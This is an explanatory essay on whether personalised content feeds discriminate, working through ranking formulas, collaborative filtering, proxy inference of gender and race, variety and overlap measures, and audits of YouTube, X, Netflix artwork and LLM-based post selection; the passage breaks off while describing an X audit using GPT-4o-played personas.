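# Algorithmic profiling in content feeds, and whether it is discrimination

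## What is claimed when a feed is called discriminatory?

Most social media, video and news platforms choose what to show each user individually. A recommender system picks and ranks the items, producing a personalised feed. Researchers often compare this with an older design, the chronological feed, which lists posts from the accounts a user follows in order of time. A recommender system ranks items using what it infers about the user, usually their tastes and sometimes a good deal more. Milano and Prunkl, in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, call this inference algorithmic profiling, an automated process that extrapolates information about a person from personal data.

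Critics say feeds that profile their users sort people by sex, race, age or politics, narrow what each person sees, and distort their picture of the world. All of this is often called discrimination, but the word covers several accusations, and evidence for one may not support another.

Suppose Mara and Jonas join the same video platform on the same day and both skip the opening menu of interests, so the platform knows almost nothing about them. TikTok (2023) says its own feed starts such users on a general selection of popular videos and begins to personalise with their first likes, comments and replays. Mara replays a clip about rebuilding an engine. Jonas swipes past it and watches someone bake bread. A week later, the news in Mara's feed is about a strike at a car plant, and the news in Jonas's is about the cost of school meals. Neither entered their sex, age or political party, and neither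 has seen the other's feed.

The system does not need a theory of Mara's character to go from showing her engine clips to showing her news about strikes. The basic inference, according to a later TikTok guide, is that if you and another user have engaged with two of the same videos, the system may predict that you will also engage with a third video that user engaged with. Mara's replay makes her similar to other people who replay engine clips, so the system predicts that she is likely to engage with the news they watched. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical article on recommendation and authenticity, says that most social media recommenders rely on how similar users engaged with similar posts. Brown notes that age, gender, location and social connections can all affect which users count as similar, but past behaviour weighs most.

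### How a feed chooses the next item

*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) divides recommendation into four stages. The first is moderation, in which automated filters remove items that break the platform's rules or flag them to be ranked lower later. Platforms typically do this once, with the same result for every user, while the three later stages are personalized.

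Candidate generation comes next. No platform can examine millions of items closely each time somebody opens the app, so a rough method that takes little computation picks out perhaps 500 that might interest the user. The number varies, and *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that the 2025 version of X's published code gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from other accounts. An item that misses this cut never reaches the later stages, however well it would have scored there.

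In the ranking stage, the platform gives each remaining item a score and sorts the items by it. It then re-ranks the list as a whole, because items that are attractive individually can still be monotonous together. Instagram, for instance, has penalised successive posts from the same author, and TikTok replaces neighbouring videos that are too alike. Platforms also have a commercial reason to add variety. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) points out that less variety may hold users better in the short term but spoil their experience in the long term. The large platforms follow this outline, although the stages are less separate in practice. X, for example, filters posts both before and after it ranks them.

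Ranking does most to decide the order of the feed. Brown reproduces a simplified version of the sum that Thorburn and colleagues use to explain it:

Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Pr(like) is the estimated probability that this user will like this item if it appears, and dwell time is how long the user will spend on it. The last three terms estimate whether the item belongs to a category the platform wants to rank lower. The numbers in front of the terms are weights that set how much each reaction or defect counts.

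This example counts only likes, comments and shares, weighted 1, 3 and 10, and uses invented probabilities. The model predicts that Mara will like the strike report with probability 0.10, comment on it with probability 0.04 and share it with probability 0.02, so its score for her is 0.10 + 0.12 + 0.20 = 0.42. Her probabilities for the school meals report are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.01, which give a score of 0.18, so the strike report comes first in her feed. Jonas's probabilities are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.005 for the strike report and 0.08, 0.04 and 0.03 for the school meals report. These give scores of 0.12 and 0.50, so the school meals report comes first in his.

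The same formula with the same weights has produced two different front pages. The penalty terms cannot account for the difference, since a report that looks like clickbait looks like clickbait whoever is watching. Only the predictions differ, and the predictions come from what each of them did in the first week. (Some platforms go further and personalise the weights as well. Thorburn and colleagues give Facebook's News Feed as an example.)

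A complaint about a feed can be aimed at its predictions or its weights. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) distinguish between predicting a reaction, which is a forecasting task, and deciding how much that reaction should count, which is a judgement by the platform. X's 2023 scoring formula gave a predicted reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. The weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0, which could reorder users' feeds even if their behaviour stayed the same. Weights can also be negative. In X's May description of its algorithm (X, 2026), a predicted block, mute or report lowers a post's score.

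So a critic might say that a platform forecasts badly for some group of users, perhaps because it has less data on them. Or the critic might accept that the forecasts are accurate and object to what the platform chose to reward. Outsiders have often had trouble telling which complaint fits. In the 2025 code that Bekavac and Mayer examined, all 30 ranking weights stood at a default of zero, with the working values set somewhere outside the release. X added working values to its public code on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported. (The headline means that copying a link is worth forty times more than a like.)

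### Four separate claims

Someone who objects to Mara's and Jonas's feeds may mean that the two see different things. This is separation, which is found by comparing users, or groups of users, at one time. They may instead mean that Mara now sees less variety than on her first day. This is narrowing, which is found by comparing one user's feed with her own earlier feed. People use "filter bubble", the writer Eli Pariser's phrase, for both.

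A further claim is about Mara's beliefs. She may have come to think that strikes are far more common than they are, or that everyone is as angry about fuel prices as the people in her feed. Nobody can establish this from a log of videos. Another claim, which makes "discrimination" a serious charge, is that the platform has wronged somebody by treating people differently.

Each claim needs different support. Checking for separation requires two people's feeds from the same period, and checking for narrowing requires one person's feed from two periods. To show that the feed distorted Mara's beliefs, a researcher has to ask her what she thinks, compare her answers with the facts, and find evidence that any errors came from the feed rather than from her newspaper or her brother-in-law. Measurement alone cannot establish wrongdoing, which also depends on what platforms owe their users.

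The research literature does not always distinguish between kinds of effect. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina et al., 2024) reviews 144 articles and sorts the reported effects by level. It classes a filter bubble as an effect on an individual, and echo chambers and polarisation as properties of a whole system of users. It notes that people who write about social media often use "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" interchangeably, and it counts at least twelve definitions of polarisation.

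### Variety and overlap

Two simple measures make it easy to see that separation and narrowing can come apart. Entropy measures the variety of one feed. Sort the items into categories, write p for the share of the feed that falls in each category, and compute

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy, measured in bits, is zero when every item in a feed belongs to one category and highest when the items are spread evenly across all categories. Overlap compares two users' feeds by dividing the number of items both users saw by the number that at least one of them saw. It ranges from zero, when they saw none of the same items, to one, when they saw all the same items.

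Suppose the platform carries four topics, A, B, C and D. For simplicity, each topic counts as a single item when computing overlap. Mara and Jonas start out seeing all four equally. Each topic has a share of one quarter and contributes ¼ × 2 = ½ bit, so each feed has an entropy of 2 bits. The two feeds overlap completely. The first row of the table shows this starting point, and the other rows show where the feeds might be a month later.

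| Mara sees | Jonas sees | Entropy of each feed | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | 2 bits | 4 of 4 |
| A, B | C, D | 1 bit | 0 of 4 |
| A, B | A, B | 1 bit | 2 of 2 |
| A, B, C, D | E, F, G, H | 2 bits | 0 of 8 |

In the second row, the feeds have both narrowed and separated, since each has lost half its entropy and the two users no longer share a topic. The third row shows narrowing without separation. A platform that pushed the same two subjects to everybody would produce this result, and a study that only compared users with each other would miss it. In the last row, the platform has added four more topics and Jonas has moved to them entirely. He and Mara now share no topics, but neither feed has lost any variety.

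Both measures have limits. Entropy depends on how the researcher draws the categories, so figures from a study with five broad topics can't sensibly be compared with figures from a study with fifty narrow ones. It also doesn't reflect what the categories are, so replacing all the news in a feed with an equal amount of celebrity gossip leaves the entropy unchanged. Overlap doesn't account for quantity. If 99% of Mara's feed is about A and 1% about B, and Jonas's is the other way round, their overlap by topic is complete because both have seen both topics, although the feeds are near opposites. Overlap by topic can also be high while overlap by video is low. Two people who each watch 100 videos on the same topics, and share 20 of those videos, have an overlap by video of 20 in 180, or 11%.

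### Beliefs and wrongs

A feed can distort beliefs without separation or narrowing. Suppose Mara and Jonas have identical feeds, spread evenly over four topics, and both contain the same false report about a vaccine. Entropy is at its maximum and overlap is complete, but both of them may now believe something untrue. A narrow feed also need not distort beliefs. If a man's feed shows only chess but he gets his political news from the radio, his political beliefs may be no less accurate than anyone else's.

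Anti-discrimination law forbids certain kinds of unequal treatment based on protected attributes, such as sex or race. Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of such an attribute. A platform would do this if it withheld an engineering job from women because they are women. Indirect discrimination arises from a rule that does not mention the attribute but disadvantages people who have it without adequate justification. Philosophers' definitions do not always follow these legal ones.

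Separation between feeds can occur with no sign of a wrong. A Portuguese speaker and a Finnish speaker may have hardly any videos in common, and neither has an obvious complaint. A serious complaint can also arise when feeds barely differ. If the job advertisement is the only item missing from a woman's feed, she and a male colleague may share 999 of the 1,000 items that either of them saw, and no measure of overall overlap would reveal the omission. A complaint can arise even when feeds are identical. If a platform shows every user the same videos, all without captions, a deaf user gets much less from the feed than a hearing user, and a lawyer could argue that the uniform rule is indirect discrimination on grounds of disability.

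Personalised feeds mostly raise a less clear-cut case, in which nobody has told the system about the attribute but it uses a proxy, meaning something in the data that varies with the attribute. Milano and Prunkl describe a well-known example from outside social media, an American health-care algorithm that used a year's medical spending as a stand-in for how ill a patient was. Spending also varied with race, because access to care was unequal and Black patients used less of it than equally ill white patients. The algorithm therefore rated Black patients as lower risks.

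A feed's ranking model can use a proxy for sex without anyone choosing it. If men replay engine clips more often than women do, Mara's first replay is some evidence that she is a man, though she is a woman. The model can still group her with other people who replay engine clips and show her the news they watch, even if its data doesn't include sex.

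## How can a feed sort people by attributes it was never given?

Mara's engine clip can change the news she sees through collaborative filtering, which recommends to each user whatever similar users liked. Amazon launched the first widely known large-scale version in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. The simplest measures of similarity between two users use only what each has watched.

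### Finding similar users

A hypothetical small platform has four kinds of video: cars, style, crime news and arts news. It stores each user as a vector, here a list of four numbers in that order, with a 1 for each kind the user has watched and a 0 for each kind they haven't. Paul watches cars and crime news, so his vector is (1, 0, 1, 0). Rosa watches style and arts news, so hers is (0, 1, 0, 1). Mara has just joined and has watched one car video, so her vector is (1, 0, 0, 0).

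A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If no entries are negative, the cosine ranges from 0, for users with nothing in common, to 1, for users who watch the same things in the same proportions.

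Mara and Paul: 1 ÷ (√1 × √2) = 0.71

Mara and Rosa: 0 ÷ (√1 × √2) = 0

To choose news for Mara, the system averages the other users' entries, weighting each user by their similarity to her. Rosa's weight is zero, so only Paul's entries affect the result. Crime news scores 1 and arts news scores 0, so Mara gets crime news. The vectors don't record gender, so the calculation doesn't use the fact that Paul is a man.

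Gender affects Mara's recommendations through the users she is compared with. Suppose the platform has 100 men and 100 women, and 60 of the men and 20 of the women watch car videos. Only those 80 people are at all similar to Mara, and three-quarters of them are men. If half of these men and a tenth of these women also watch crime news, that is 32 of the 80, so Mara's score for crime news is about 0.40 (treating all 80 as equally similar to her). If she were compared only with the women who watch car videos, her score would be 0.10.

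### How much a click reveals

Based on the same figures, a user who clicks on a car video is more likely to be a man. Before the click, a new user is as likely to be a man as a woman, so the odds are 1 to 1. Men click at a rate of 60% and women at 20%, so a click triples the odds to 3 to 1, a 75% probability that the user is a man. A second, independent click on something with the same rates raises the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. Counting people gives the same answer, because 36 of the 100 men and 4 of the 100 women would click on both.

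It matters that the clicks are independent, meaning that men who clicked on the first item are no more likely than other men to click on the second, and likewise among women. Clicks on two engine clips would not be independent, because anyone who likes one probably likes the other, so the second click adds little evidence. Skipping a video is also evidence. Men skip the car video 40% of the time and women 80%, so if the odds were even before, a skip halves the odds that the user is a man and leaves a 67% probability that the user is a woman.

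A feed can infer an attribute such as gender by combining many weak signals. If 55% of men and 45% of women click on something, one click raises the probability that a user is a man from 50% to only 55%, but ten independent clicks of that kind raise it to 88%. Platforms have far more than ten signals to use. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves a record of over half a million videos.

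This is inference by proxy, but a recommender need not calculate the 75%, which is the share of men among the users similar to Mara. It can simply recommend what those users liked. The inference would also be wrong for Mara. After two such clicks she is one of four women in a group with 36 men, and all 40 get much the same recommendations. Sorting by proxy therefore does not sort people exactly by sex, although the average man's feed would still differ from the average woman's.

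### Vectors that the system learns

Counting the videos two users have both watched is a poor way to measure their similarity on a large platform. Each user sees only a tiny fraction of the videos, so two people with identical tastes may have none in common and get a similarity of zero.

A better method, matrix factorisation, came out of a contest that Netflix opened in 2006, when it released 100 million film ratings by half a million users. The ratings can be arranged in a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, most of it empty. Matrix factorisation finds a short list of numbers for each user and another for each film, so that combining a user's list with a film's list roughly reproduces the known ratings. The same calculation then predicts the missing ones. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's toy example, the numbers measure how funny and how informative a video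 is, and how much each user cares about each quality. The algorithm does not label these qualities, but with enough ratings it will recover something like film genres without being given any information about genre.

Current systems often use longer lists, called embeddings, with hundreds or thousands of numbers. According to the description X published in May 2026, one part of its model turns a user's features and engagement history into an embedding, and another does the same for posts. The system then retrieves the posts whose embeddings have the highest dot product with the user's. The dot product is the cosine calculation without the division. If embeddings had only two numbers, Mara's might be (0.9, 0.2), crime news (0.8, 0.1) and arts news (0.1, 0.9). Crime news would then score 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for her, and arts news 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.27. Crime news could get an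 embedding close to Mara's simply because people who watch car videos often watch it too.

A recommender can learn something close to users' gender from their ratings, just as it can learn genres. Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022), in *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, tested this on about a million film ratings from 6,040 users and 2.8 million music-listening records from 19,972 users. They trained a recommender on the viewing or listening records alone, then froze it and trained a second network to predict each user's gender from the recommender's vectors. The second network's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of men and the share of women it classified correctly, was about 0.71 for films and 0.72 for music, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

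Those signals are clear, but far from certain for any one person. The recommendations themselves also contain some of the information. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, predicted gender from what a system recommended to a user, with 76% accuracy on the same well-known film dataset. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 0.71 because it is ordinary accuracy, and about 72% of the users in Ganhör and colleagues' version of the dataset are men, so answering "man" every time would have done nearly as well.

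The groups a recommender forms need not match any that people recognise. Brown contrasts recommenders with insurance actuaries, who use familiar categories such as young male drivers. A recommender uses whatever grouping predicts engagement, so a recent purchase of a novelty sweater may matter more than age or gender. The method does not guarantee sorting by gender, so each system has to be checked for it.

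### Can a small difference grow?

The examples so far describe a single moment, but feeds update constantly. In *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated what repeated recommendation might do to two groups that start out alike. Each simulated user has a male or female label and a vector of 21 numbers, each representing how prominent one political issue is in what the user receives. The starting numbers are random and unrelated to the labels. The simulation then runs a cycle 150 times.

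It first scores how similar user i is to every other user j:

Sᵢⱼ = cosine similarity of i and j + β (if i and j have the same label)

The bonus β is small. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into the probability that user i receives content from user j:

Pᵢⱼ = exp(Sᵢⱼ / τ) ÷ the sum of exp(Sᵢₖ / τ) over all other users k

The temperature τ sets how strongly the system concentrates on the best matches. Take two possible sources that are equally similar to Mara except that one shares her label, and let β be 0.1. With τ at 1, the source with her label is 1.1 times as likely to be chosen. With τ at 0.05, it is 7.4 times as likely. (These values are for illustration.)

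Finally, the simulation updates each user's vector. For every issue, it multiplies the user's current number by the number in the incoming content, adds a fraction of the result to the user's number, and rescales the vector to sum to one. An issue that is already prominent therefore gains more. Suppose there were only two issues, Mara started at 50% on each, and she kept receiving content that was 60% about crime, with the whole product added each time. Her share for crime would rise to 53%, 57%, 60%, and then 63%, which is higher than the share in the content.

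Tan and colleagues found that the two groups received increasingly different issues. A larger bonus widened this difference until the effect levelled off, while a higher temperature kept it smaller. A slight preference for users with the same label can therefore build up into a visible difference between groups.

It is unclear how much this explains about YouTube, because the researchers assumed the gender bonus without measuring it and say that their model does not identify the platform's actual mechanism. They also assumed the update rule, choosing it because simple averaging would tend to pull everyone towards the middle. And the bonus gives the simulated system a gender label, which a real feed may lack. A more charitable reading treats the label as shorthand for shared non-political viewing, since the "male-coded" test accounts in the researchers' accompanying YouTube audit watched cars,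 sports and gaming. On that reading, the bonus plays the same role as the car entry in Mara's vector.

Even on that reading, the model doesn't explain why one group in particular should end up with crime news. Tan and colleagues report that it reproduces the issue differences they found on YouTube, but its equations treat all 21 issues alike and both labels alike, so they can explain only why the two groups end up with different news.

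### The Netflix posters

In October 2018 the writer and podcast host Stacia L. Brown asked other Black Netflix subscribers whether the service was showing them posters with Black cast members. Her poster for *Like Father* showed the Black actors Leonard Ouzts and Blaire Brooks, who by her estimate had about ten minutes of screen time, instead of the film's white stars, Kristen Bell and Kelsey Grammer. According to TheWrap's *Netflix Denies Serving Up Posters Based on Users' Race* (2018), she saw a similar pattern with other titles, including *Love Actually*, whose poster showed Chiwetel Ejiofor. White subscribers replied with the different images they had been shown for some of the same titles. Colorlines' *Is Netflix Misleading You Based on Your Race?* includes several of these images.

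Netflix denied reports that it looked at demographics when personalising artwork. It said it did not ask members for their race, gender or ethnicity and so could not use them. "The only information we use is a member's viewing history," a spokesperson told TheWrap.

Netflix explained in 2017 how viewing history could affect a poster. A member who watched many romances might see Matt Damon and Minnie Driver on the image for *Good Will Hunting*, while one who watched many comedies might see Robin Williams. The company relied on the data to determine which signals to use, as Dezeen's *Netflix targets different film artworks to suit users' viewing habits* reported, and did not write such rules by hand. Slides from a 2018 talk on the method at QCon, a software conference, describe a system that usually picks a personalised image but sometimes picks one at random, and learns from how members respond.

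Suppose members who have watched many films with Black leads play *Like Father* more often when the poster shows Ouzts and Brooks. The system will learn to show them that poster. If Black members have such viewing histories more often than white members do, they will also see the poster more often, even if Netflix has never recorded anyone's race. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, the complaints and the company's reply do not contradict each other, because targeting by race can emerge from personalising by viewing history.

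That makes the complaints plausible, but it doesn't show how common the pattern was. The evidence is screenshots from people who chose to post them, and Netflix said its images change regularly. A proper test would have compared the posters shown to a large sample of Black and white members.

Morris (2016), in *Netflix says Geography, Age, and Gender Are 'Garbage' for Predicting Taste*, reported that Netflix used one predictive algorithm worldwide and treated demographic data as almost irrelevant. This may be because taste has little to do with age or gender, or because viewing history already contains most of what they would add. In the second case, a company could truthfully say that demographic data was useless to it while its recommendations still differed by group.

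### Ranking posts by their text

A recent experiment separated these possibilities for people who write posts, but not for those who read them. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, asked language models to choose among 10,000 Twitter/X posts by 1,000 people. These people had reported their gender, age, race, ideology, party, education, income, marital status and religiosity in a survey, so the researchers did not have to guess these attributes from the posts.

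The researchers sorted the posts by date into 100 pools of 100 and had three models pick ten from each pool. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, from July 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. All were at least a year old when the paper appeared in November 2026. The researchers used six versions of the instructions. In one, they asked only for a ranking. In the others, they asked for posts that would interest a general audience, be popular, generate engagement, inform, or provoke debate.

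The researchers also varied the information that came with each post, using five levels. One level gave the models only the text. Another added figures about the author's account, such as the number of followers, and a third instead added the post's likes and retweets. The fourth included both sets of figures, and the fifth also included the author's survey answers. Three models, six instructions and five levels of information made 90 conditions, all of which used the same pools of posts. The researchers calculated each group's "skew" by subtracting its share of the posts the models passed over from its share of the posts they picked.

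The models' selections were skewed even when they were given only the text of the posts. Authors aged 65 and over were over-represented by 3.5 percentage points on average, and authors aged 25 to 34 were under-represented by 2.7. All three models under-represented Black authors, by between 1.6 and 2.7 points. The skew by gender was less consistent. Claude and Gemini picked more posts by men, while GPT-4o Mini picked slightly more by women.

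Much of the age gap arises because the models strongly favoured posts about news and social issues. Under the plain ranking instruction, the share of such posts was 27.6 percentage points higher among the picked posts than among the rest. They made up 15.3% of posts by authors aged 18 to 24 and 48.7% of posts by those aged 65 and over. A model that favours these posts will therefore pick older authors more often, whether or not it has any information about age.

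Topic and style did not fully explain the associations between authors' demographic groups and the models' choices. Before the researchers controlled for measured features of the posts, 78 of these associations were statistically significant. With the controls, the typical association shrank by about a third, and 25 of the 78 lost significance. The remaining associations could come from aspects of language that the researchers did not measure, or from the models detecting something about the author's identity. A separate test, which asked the models to state authors' demographics from single posts, offers little evidence that they detect identity. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini mostly refused. Claude got race right 79% of the time, but 79% of the authors were white, and it identified only 17% of the Black authors as Black. Still, a model might use information that it does not state when asked.

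Adding platform metadata generally made the skew larger. The models used likes and follower counts, which reflect earlier inequalities in attention. Picked posts came from authors with an average of about 57,000 followers when the models had only the text, and about 116,000 when they also had the post's likes and retweets. The table compares the text-only level with the fullest level, in percentage points, using the median across models and instructions.

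| Authors | Text only | Text, metadata and demographics |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | +4.0 | +8.2 |
| Centrist | −5.0 | −9.1 |
| Republican | +1.3 | −2.5 |
| Highest income bracket | +3.7 | +6.8 |
| High-school education | −3.2 | −5.7 |
| Black | −2.1 | −2.4 |

Most of the change in the second column came from the metadata. Also disclosing the survey answers changed the choices comparatively little. Groups in this experiment fared unequally even though the demographic data mattered little, because the choices were already skewed without it. There were exceptions. Older authors lost part of their advantage once the models had metadata, and when the instruction asked for informative posts, disclosure added slightly more skew than metadata did.

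The instruction often mattered more than the author's disclosed identity. Averaged over the three models, men's over-representation in the text-only condition was close to zero when the instruction was to select popular or engaging posts, and 11.5 points when it was to select posts that would provoke debate. The choice of weights in an ordinary feed can similarly change which gender gets attention, even when that choice makes no reference to gender.

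These findings concern whose posts a feed shows. They aren't direct evidence of whether men and women see different feeds, because the models chose posts for no particular user and had no user history or feedback. The survey panel was older and more politically centrist than the platform's users, and some groups were very small (only 17 authors were Asian), so the size of each gap is less certain than the general finding.

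### Why deleting the attribute doesn't remove the sorting

Keeping gender, race and age out of the system does not always stop it from sorting people by them. In the example with Paul and Rosa, the system had none of this data, and Mara still got the news that car-watching men liked. Removing the car entry would help, but it would leave the system with nothing to go on. Deleting demographic data probably makes the most difference for new users. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, such data is useful when someone first joins, but its importance falls quickly once they leave a record of behaviour.

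Facebook's advertising tool Lookalike Audiences let an advertiser supply a list of people and reach others who resembled them. Facebook then created Special Ad Audiences, a version that did not use demographic features as inputs. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019) compared the two by running the same advertisements through both. The new version's audiences were almost as skewed by gender and age as the old version's. The evidence on race was less direct, because Facebook did not report delivery by race, but it suggested that the new version could skew by race too.

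A more ambitious approach tries to remove the traces of an attribute from the learned vectors. Ganhör and colleagues did this with adversarial training. A second network learned to predict users' gender from the recommender's vectors, while the recommender learned both to predict what users would like and to make the second network fail. After training, a fresh network could still recover gender with a balanced accuracy of 0.57 for films and 0.61 for music, down from about 0.71 and 0.72. For films, the second network had fallen close to guessing during training, but the fresh network's result showed that some information about gender remained.

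The film recommender got slightly worse, falling from 0.621 to 0.593 on a standard measure of how well a system ranks relevant items. Even that drop may have had little to do with gender, because an unmodified recommender fell to 0.591 when the researchers took it, too, from the end of training instead of from its best point. The loss of quality is clearer with a cruder method. Hayder et al. (2026), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, mixed random items into users' recommendations and found that gender became harder to infer as the recommendations got worse.

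Adversarial training also needs the data that a blind system does without. The additional network has to learn from users whose gender is already on record, so *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations* (2018) limits the method to private attributes known during training. The platform may not need that information for everyone. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) notes that earlier researchers inferred gender from ratings after only a small set of users had disclosed theirs. But Netflix says it has never asked anyone's race. A company in that position would have to ask some of its members, or estimate their race from what they watch, before it could train its system to ignore race.

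## Does a feed respond to who a user is, or to what the user does?

Suppose a researcher compares the feeds of a thousand men and a thousand women and finds that the men get more crime news. The platform may use gender to choose what to show, or it may ignore gender and recommend crime news to people who watch car videos, which more of the men do. The researcher would see the same difference either way, but the complaint is different. If the platform uses gender, a woman who watches exactly what her brother watches still gets a different feed from his, but if it responds only to what they watch, she gets much the same one.

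Comparing real men with real women cannot show whether a feed responds to a user's profile or behavior, because the two groups differ in both. Test accounts, which researchers run themselves to see what a platform shows them, should separate the two better, but researchers often change both at once. They give one account a woman's name, script it to watch what they take to be women's videos, and then cannot tell whether the platform responded to the name or the viewing.

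### Holding behaviour fixed

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, give a formula for the effect that such audits miss:

Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

Y is whatever the researcher measures about a feed, such as the share of its posts that are political, and E is its expected (average) value. The signal s is something the platform can see or readily infer about the user, such as a birth date. The policy π is the rule by which the user reacts to each item. Only the signal differs between the two terms, so Δ is how much the average of Y changes when the platform receives a different signal about a user who would react in the same way to anything it showed.

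Most audits estimate something else:

E[Y | s₁, π₁] − E[Y | s₀, π₀]

Here both the signal and the policy have changed. Invented figures for the share of crime stories in four accounts' news show how misleading that can be.

| | Watches car videos | Watches style videos |
|---|---|---|
| Profile says man | 18% | 10% |
| Profile says woman | 17% | 9% |

An audit that compares a "man" who watches car videos with a "woman" who watches style videos gets 18% for the man and 9% for the woman, and reports a gender gap of nine points. Only one of those points comes from the profile, and the other eight come from the viewing. The man's figure would also be eight points lower if he watched style videos.

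A user's clicks can still vary when the policy is held fixed. Suppose two copies of Mara, the user from earlier sections who replays engine clips, have different birth dates, but both would replay any engine clip they came across. If the platform shows the older copy fewer of them, she will replay fewer, and the two feeds will drift further apart. Δ includes all of that drift in the effect of the birth date, which seems right, since the difference in birth dates started it.

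Feeds also differ by chance. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, ran two accounts at the same time with the same settings and the same actions. When they compared each video in one feed with each video in the other, the hashtags overlapped by only 10% on average, compared with about 20% for videos within a single feed. A researcher who had given those two accounts different genders could easily have mistaken this for discrimination. Researchers can avoid this mistake by running several copies of each account and checking whether the groups differ by more than the copies do. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) describes another way to control an account's past, by cloning test accounts from a single initial run so that they start with the same history.

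Few audits have looked at group attributes in feeds. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviewed 176 audits of search engines, social media and other platforms. Only 46 dealt with any group attribute. Of these, 38 covered gender, 17 age and 17 race, with some covering more than one. More than half of the gender studies examined whether platforms misrepresent groups, for example through stereotyped image results. Five of the 176 audits covered TikTok and two covered Instagram.

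### Similar accounts with different habits

Tan and colleagues, whose simulation of gendered feeds appears in the previous section, also audited YouTube. They ran 160 accounts under identical conditions, varying only which videos the accounts played. Half were "male-coded" and played videos about cars, sports and gaming. The other half were "female-coded" and played how-to and style videos and personal vlogs. The researchers chose these categories using data on which parts of YouTube attract more men or more women.

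Each account first watched ten seed videos, eight from its gendered categories and two from News & Politics. It then made 150 successive choices from YouTube's recommendations, following the same 80:20 rule, so both groups had the same target for political clicks. The accounts received 509,336 recommendations, 78,728 of them political.

Over the last 50 steps, political videos still made up a larger share of recommendations for the female-coded accounts (17.2%) than for the male-coded ones (13.4%). The gap is statistically significant, but it is smaller than the variation within each group (standard deviations of 10.1 and 7.8 points), so many male-coded accounts saw more politics than the average female-coded one.

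The accounts differed more in the kind of political videos they were recommended. Law and crime made up 17.8% of political videos recommended to male-coded accounts and 9.4% of those recommended to female-coded accounts, while defence made up 24.5% and 17.3%. Female-coded accounts got more about international affairs and about culture and the arts. The researchers tested 21 issues separately, which should produce about one significant result by chance. The gap in law and crime is much too strong to be explained that way, since chance would produce one as large about five times in a million. The defence gap could be luck, since chance would produce one as large about four times in a hundred.

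Male-coded and female-coded accounts received similar shares of right-leaning videos (11.5% and 12.5%), contrary to the stereotype that men are fed more of them. Male-coded accounts received somewhat more left-leaning videos (22.9% against 18.0%), though this difference falls just short of the usual standard of significance. Female-coded accounts received more neutral videos (70.9% against 63.3%). A language model classified the videos mainly by their titles, and its labels agreed with those of human coders about 93% of the time in a sample.

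Which group had the more varied feed depends on how one counts. Tan and colleagues calculated entropy, the measure of variety introduced earlier, in three ways:

| Categories used | Male-coded | Female-coded |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube's own video categories | 2.79 bits | 2.68 bits |
| Gendered interests, politics, everything else | 1.32 bits | 1.40 bits |
| Issues within political videos | 1.91 bits | 2.11 bits |

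All three differences are statistically significant, but the first is in the opposite direction from the other two. The first may be partly an artefact of the design, because the male-coded accounts had three interest categories and the female-coded accounts had two. If half of a feed consists of interest videos, spreading that half evenly over three categories instead of two adds about 0.29 bits, which is more than the gap in the first row. The third measure doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that the male-coded accounts saw a narrower range of political issues. Their political recommendations also overlapped more. About 29% of pairs of male-coded accounts had more than 20 recommended political videos in common, compared with 20% of pairs of female-coded accounts.

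In this audit, "gender" is a script of viewing habits, and Tan and colleagues say that "male" and "female" don't refer to anyone's identity. In the formula's terms, they held s fixed and changed π. The audit is therefore good evidence that YouTube sorts political news by what people watch when they aren't watching politics, but it offers no evidence that YouTube treats a user differently for being a woman. Gender may not even be the best name for the difference, because accounts that watched car videos might differ just as much from accounts that watched chess.

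The audit may also overstate how much real users' feeds differ by gender. Few women spend 80% of their time on YouTube watching style videos and vlogs, and many men watch some of both.

### Same habits, different birth date or name

Morosini and colleagues ran the reverse experiment on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the American presidential election, to 28 November. They wrote 14 personas by combining census demographics with the political types that the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, uses to classify Americans. One was a young Black woman in Tennessee with a bachelor's degree, liberal views and little enthusiasm for the Democratic Party. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o played each persona. For each post that X showed, the model chose to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

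Each persona was to have 80 accounts, in four groups of 20. For the woman in Tennessee, the first group matched the persona. The second connected to X through an internet address in Arizona, the third gave a birth date that made her at least 65, and the fourth had a man's name. GPT-4o's instructions described the same young woman in Tennessee on all 80 accounts, so only the information X received varied.

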